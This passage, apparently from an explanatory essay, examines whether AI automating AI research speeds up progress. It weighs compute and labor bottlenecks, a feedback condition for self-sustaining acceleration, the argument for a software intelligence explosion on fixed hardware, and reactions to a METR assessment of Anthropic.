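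Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. But experiment compute also grew quickly, and Tadepalli, who emphasizes that growth, attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

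### The 15-day cycle without the thinking

In the opening example, a researcher spent 5 days thinking, coding and reading results, and the machine ran for 10. If AI cut the 5 days to one hour, the cycle would still take just over 10 days, making it 1.49 times as fast. Cutting the researcher's part to zero would make it 1.5 times as fast.

But a company whose researchers think that fast would choose shorter tests. When thinking took 5 days, replacing the ten-day run with a five-minute one could at most triple the number of cycles. Once thinking also takes minutes, the same change would far more than triple it.

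| Thinking | Running | Whole cycle | Cycles in 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 10 days | 15 days | 1 |
| 1 hour | 10 days | 10.04 days | 1.5 |
| 5 days | 5 minutes | 5.003 days | 3 |
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 2,160 |

Fast thinking helps most with ideas that show their value in short tests. Autoresearch relies on roughly this kind of test, so it would be poor at finding something like the transformer, whose advantage over older networks almost disappears in very small tests. It might even reject such an idea hundreds of times without anyone noticing.

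The table also leaves out the machine time an AI system spends thinking. Unlike a person, an AI system needs chips to think, so its thinking and its tests compete for the same machines. Suppose that a success takes 36 tests of 10 machine-days each, or 360 machine-days in total. If an AI system thinks for 2 machine-days before each test and then needs only 18 tests, the total falls to 18 × 12 = 216. If it has to think for 10 machine-days before each test to get the same result, the total is 18 × 20 = 360, the same as without the extra thought. More thought is usually worthwhile when tests are large, but when a test takes five minutes, trying an idea often uses less machine time than thinking about it for long.

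OpenAI seems to be shifting its chips toward running models that help with its research. In July 2026, it said that the share of its research compute spent on running models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That means the share started at 1 percent or less, but the statement doesn't show how large it has become. The growth suggests that researchers at a company short of chips consider this a better use of them than some of the experiments it displaced, though OpenAI was also adding chips quickly.

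### Separate limits on labor and compute

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish several inputs that could each hold back AI research done by AI:

- Human labor runs short if AI can do only some parts of the research. People might still have to choose the projects, for example.
- Experiment compute runs short if AI systems propose more ideas than the company can test.
- Inference compute, which runs the AI researchers, limits how many can work at once and how long each can think.
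- Training compute runs short if better methods pay off only in larger training runs.

Data is another possible limit. A company can move chips between experiments, inference and training within days, but relieving one shortage this way makes another worse.

The paper then asks when progress would keep accelerating with no additional people or chips. Better methods make models more capable, and more capable models do more research, which leads to better methods. Cunningham and colleagues write the condition as a product of three numbers:

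(return to research) × (research gained per point of capability) × (points gained from better methods) > 1

This estimate uses Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks to measure capability. On that index, ten times the training compute adds about 15 points. In recent years, the efficiency of methods and the amount of research effort have both roughly tripled annually. If better methods help as much as more compute, a threefold gain in efficiency adds about 7 points. For progress to sustain itself, those 7 points alone would have to triple research effort, an increase of about 15 percent per point.

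The actual gain so far seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when coding tools had no clear benefit. If AI has since made researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point raised productivity by 9 percent. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and the staff were describing a model other than Opus 4.8. But recent points seem to have raised productivity more than earlier ones.

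The threshold could be well below or above 15 percent. Epoch AI guesses that methods improve tenfold a year when later stages of training are included. If research effort still triples, the threshold drops to between 7 and 8 percent, and the 9 percent would be enough. With the 2.1-fold improvement that Gundlach and colleagues found, the threshold rises to about 25 percent. Whether 9 percent is enough therefore depends on how fast methods improve, which researchers have found harder to measure than anything else in the calculation.

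The paper also describes how a real acceleration could be brief. If two processes each use half of a training run's compute and AI can improve only one, even eliminating that process's compute use would make the whole run only twice as efficient. Some parts have little room for improvement. A program that already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed can't become more than twice as fast on that chip. AlphaEvolve's gain on one multiplication is a small example of both limits.

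### The case for rapid progress on fixed hardware

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that software could improve very rapidly even if nobody built another chip. Their scenario begins when AI can do all the work of AI research. A company could then run far more AI systems as researchers than there are leading human researchers. Each improvement in efficiency would let it run even more of these systems on the same chips.

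Whether progress would speed up from there depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. If doubling the research effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI software, each round of improvement provides a larger workforce than the next round requires. Eth and Davidson compared the growth in efficiency with the growth in the number of researchers. They estimated that efficiency doubled about every six months, which falls between estimates of eight months for training language models and about four months for the cost of running them. They concluded that software was probably improving faster than the research effort behind it was growing.

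They consider two obstacles. Fixed hardware limits the number of experiments, and training each new model can take months. They respond that better methods reduce the computing power needed for both experiments and training runs, so each generation can work faster than the last. If a training run takes three months and efficiency doubles before each new one, the following runs take six weeks, three weeks and so on. All the runs together would take less than six months.

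This answer can count the same gain twice. A company that uses a doubling in efficiency to halve its training time can't also use that doubling to train a better model. If efficiency improves fourfold, the company could halve the training time and use the remaining doubling to improve the model. Developers have mostly preferred better models, and the longest training runs have grown from days to months. AI systems doing the research might choose shorter runs if they lose a lot of progress by waiting, or they might concentrate on changes that need no new training, such as better software around a finished model.

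Better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability, but not the compute needed for a test that must run at a particular scale. If an idea's value shows only at 10²⁴ FLOP, testing it takes that much compute, however efficient the rest of the design has become. On fixed hardware, a company could run no more of those tests than before, even as the number of AI systems doing research kept growing.

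### Progress that needs growing machines

A more serious objection is that some better methods may be useless without larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula in which capability is

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *A* is the quality of the methods and *T* is training compute. With *T* at 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 lifts *C* from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. AI researchers on fixed hardware would soon reach that point, even if they went on inventing methods that would be valuable on a bigger machine. Gundlach and colleagues' results on the transformer suggest that past progress was partly of this kind.

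Another possible explanation for those results is that researchers expected larger machines every year and looked for methods that would suit those machines. If hardware were fixed, they would have reason to look for methods that work at the size they have, and they may never have searched thoroughly for such methods. The record can't settle which explanation is right because compute grew throughout.

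After METR's assessment, Davidson reconsidered the argument in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He writes that AI has become much better at research than he had realized, and that it will probably automate the rest sooner. He also raised his estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion, but by less. He thinks a doubling of the pace rules out the strictest claims that a shortage of compute would stop AI labor from helping, but that compute could still become a bottleneck later.

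Even the claim about the strictest views may be too strong. In the earlier formula with equal weights for labor and compute, the lowest ceiling considered was twice today's pace, and METR's figures imply that AI had raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. Anthropic's supply of chips was also far from fixed. Its spending on compute has roughly quadrupled each year, so its AI researchers could run many more experiments than human researchers could a year before.

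In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes METR's findings as a sign that, on a simple extrapolation, full automation could be less than a year away. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is important evidence about a company whose chip supply is growing, which is the most likely situation, but weak evidence about progress on fixed hardware. To test the fixed-hardware case, a company would have to hold its experiment compute steady for many months while its automated researchers improved, and no leading company has a commercial reason to do so.
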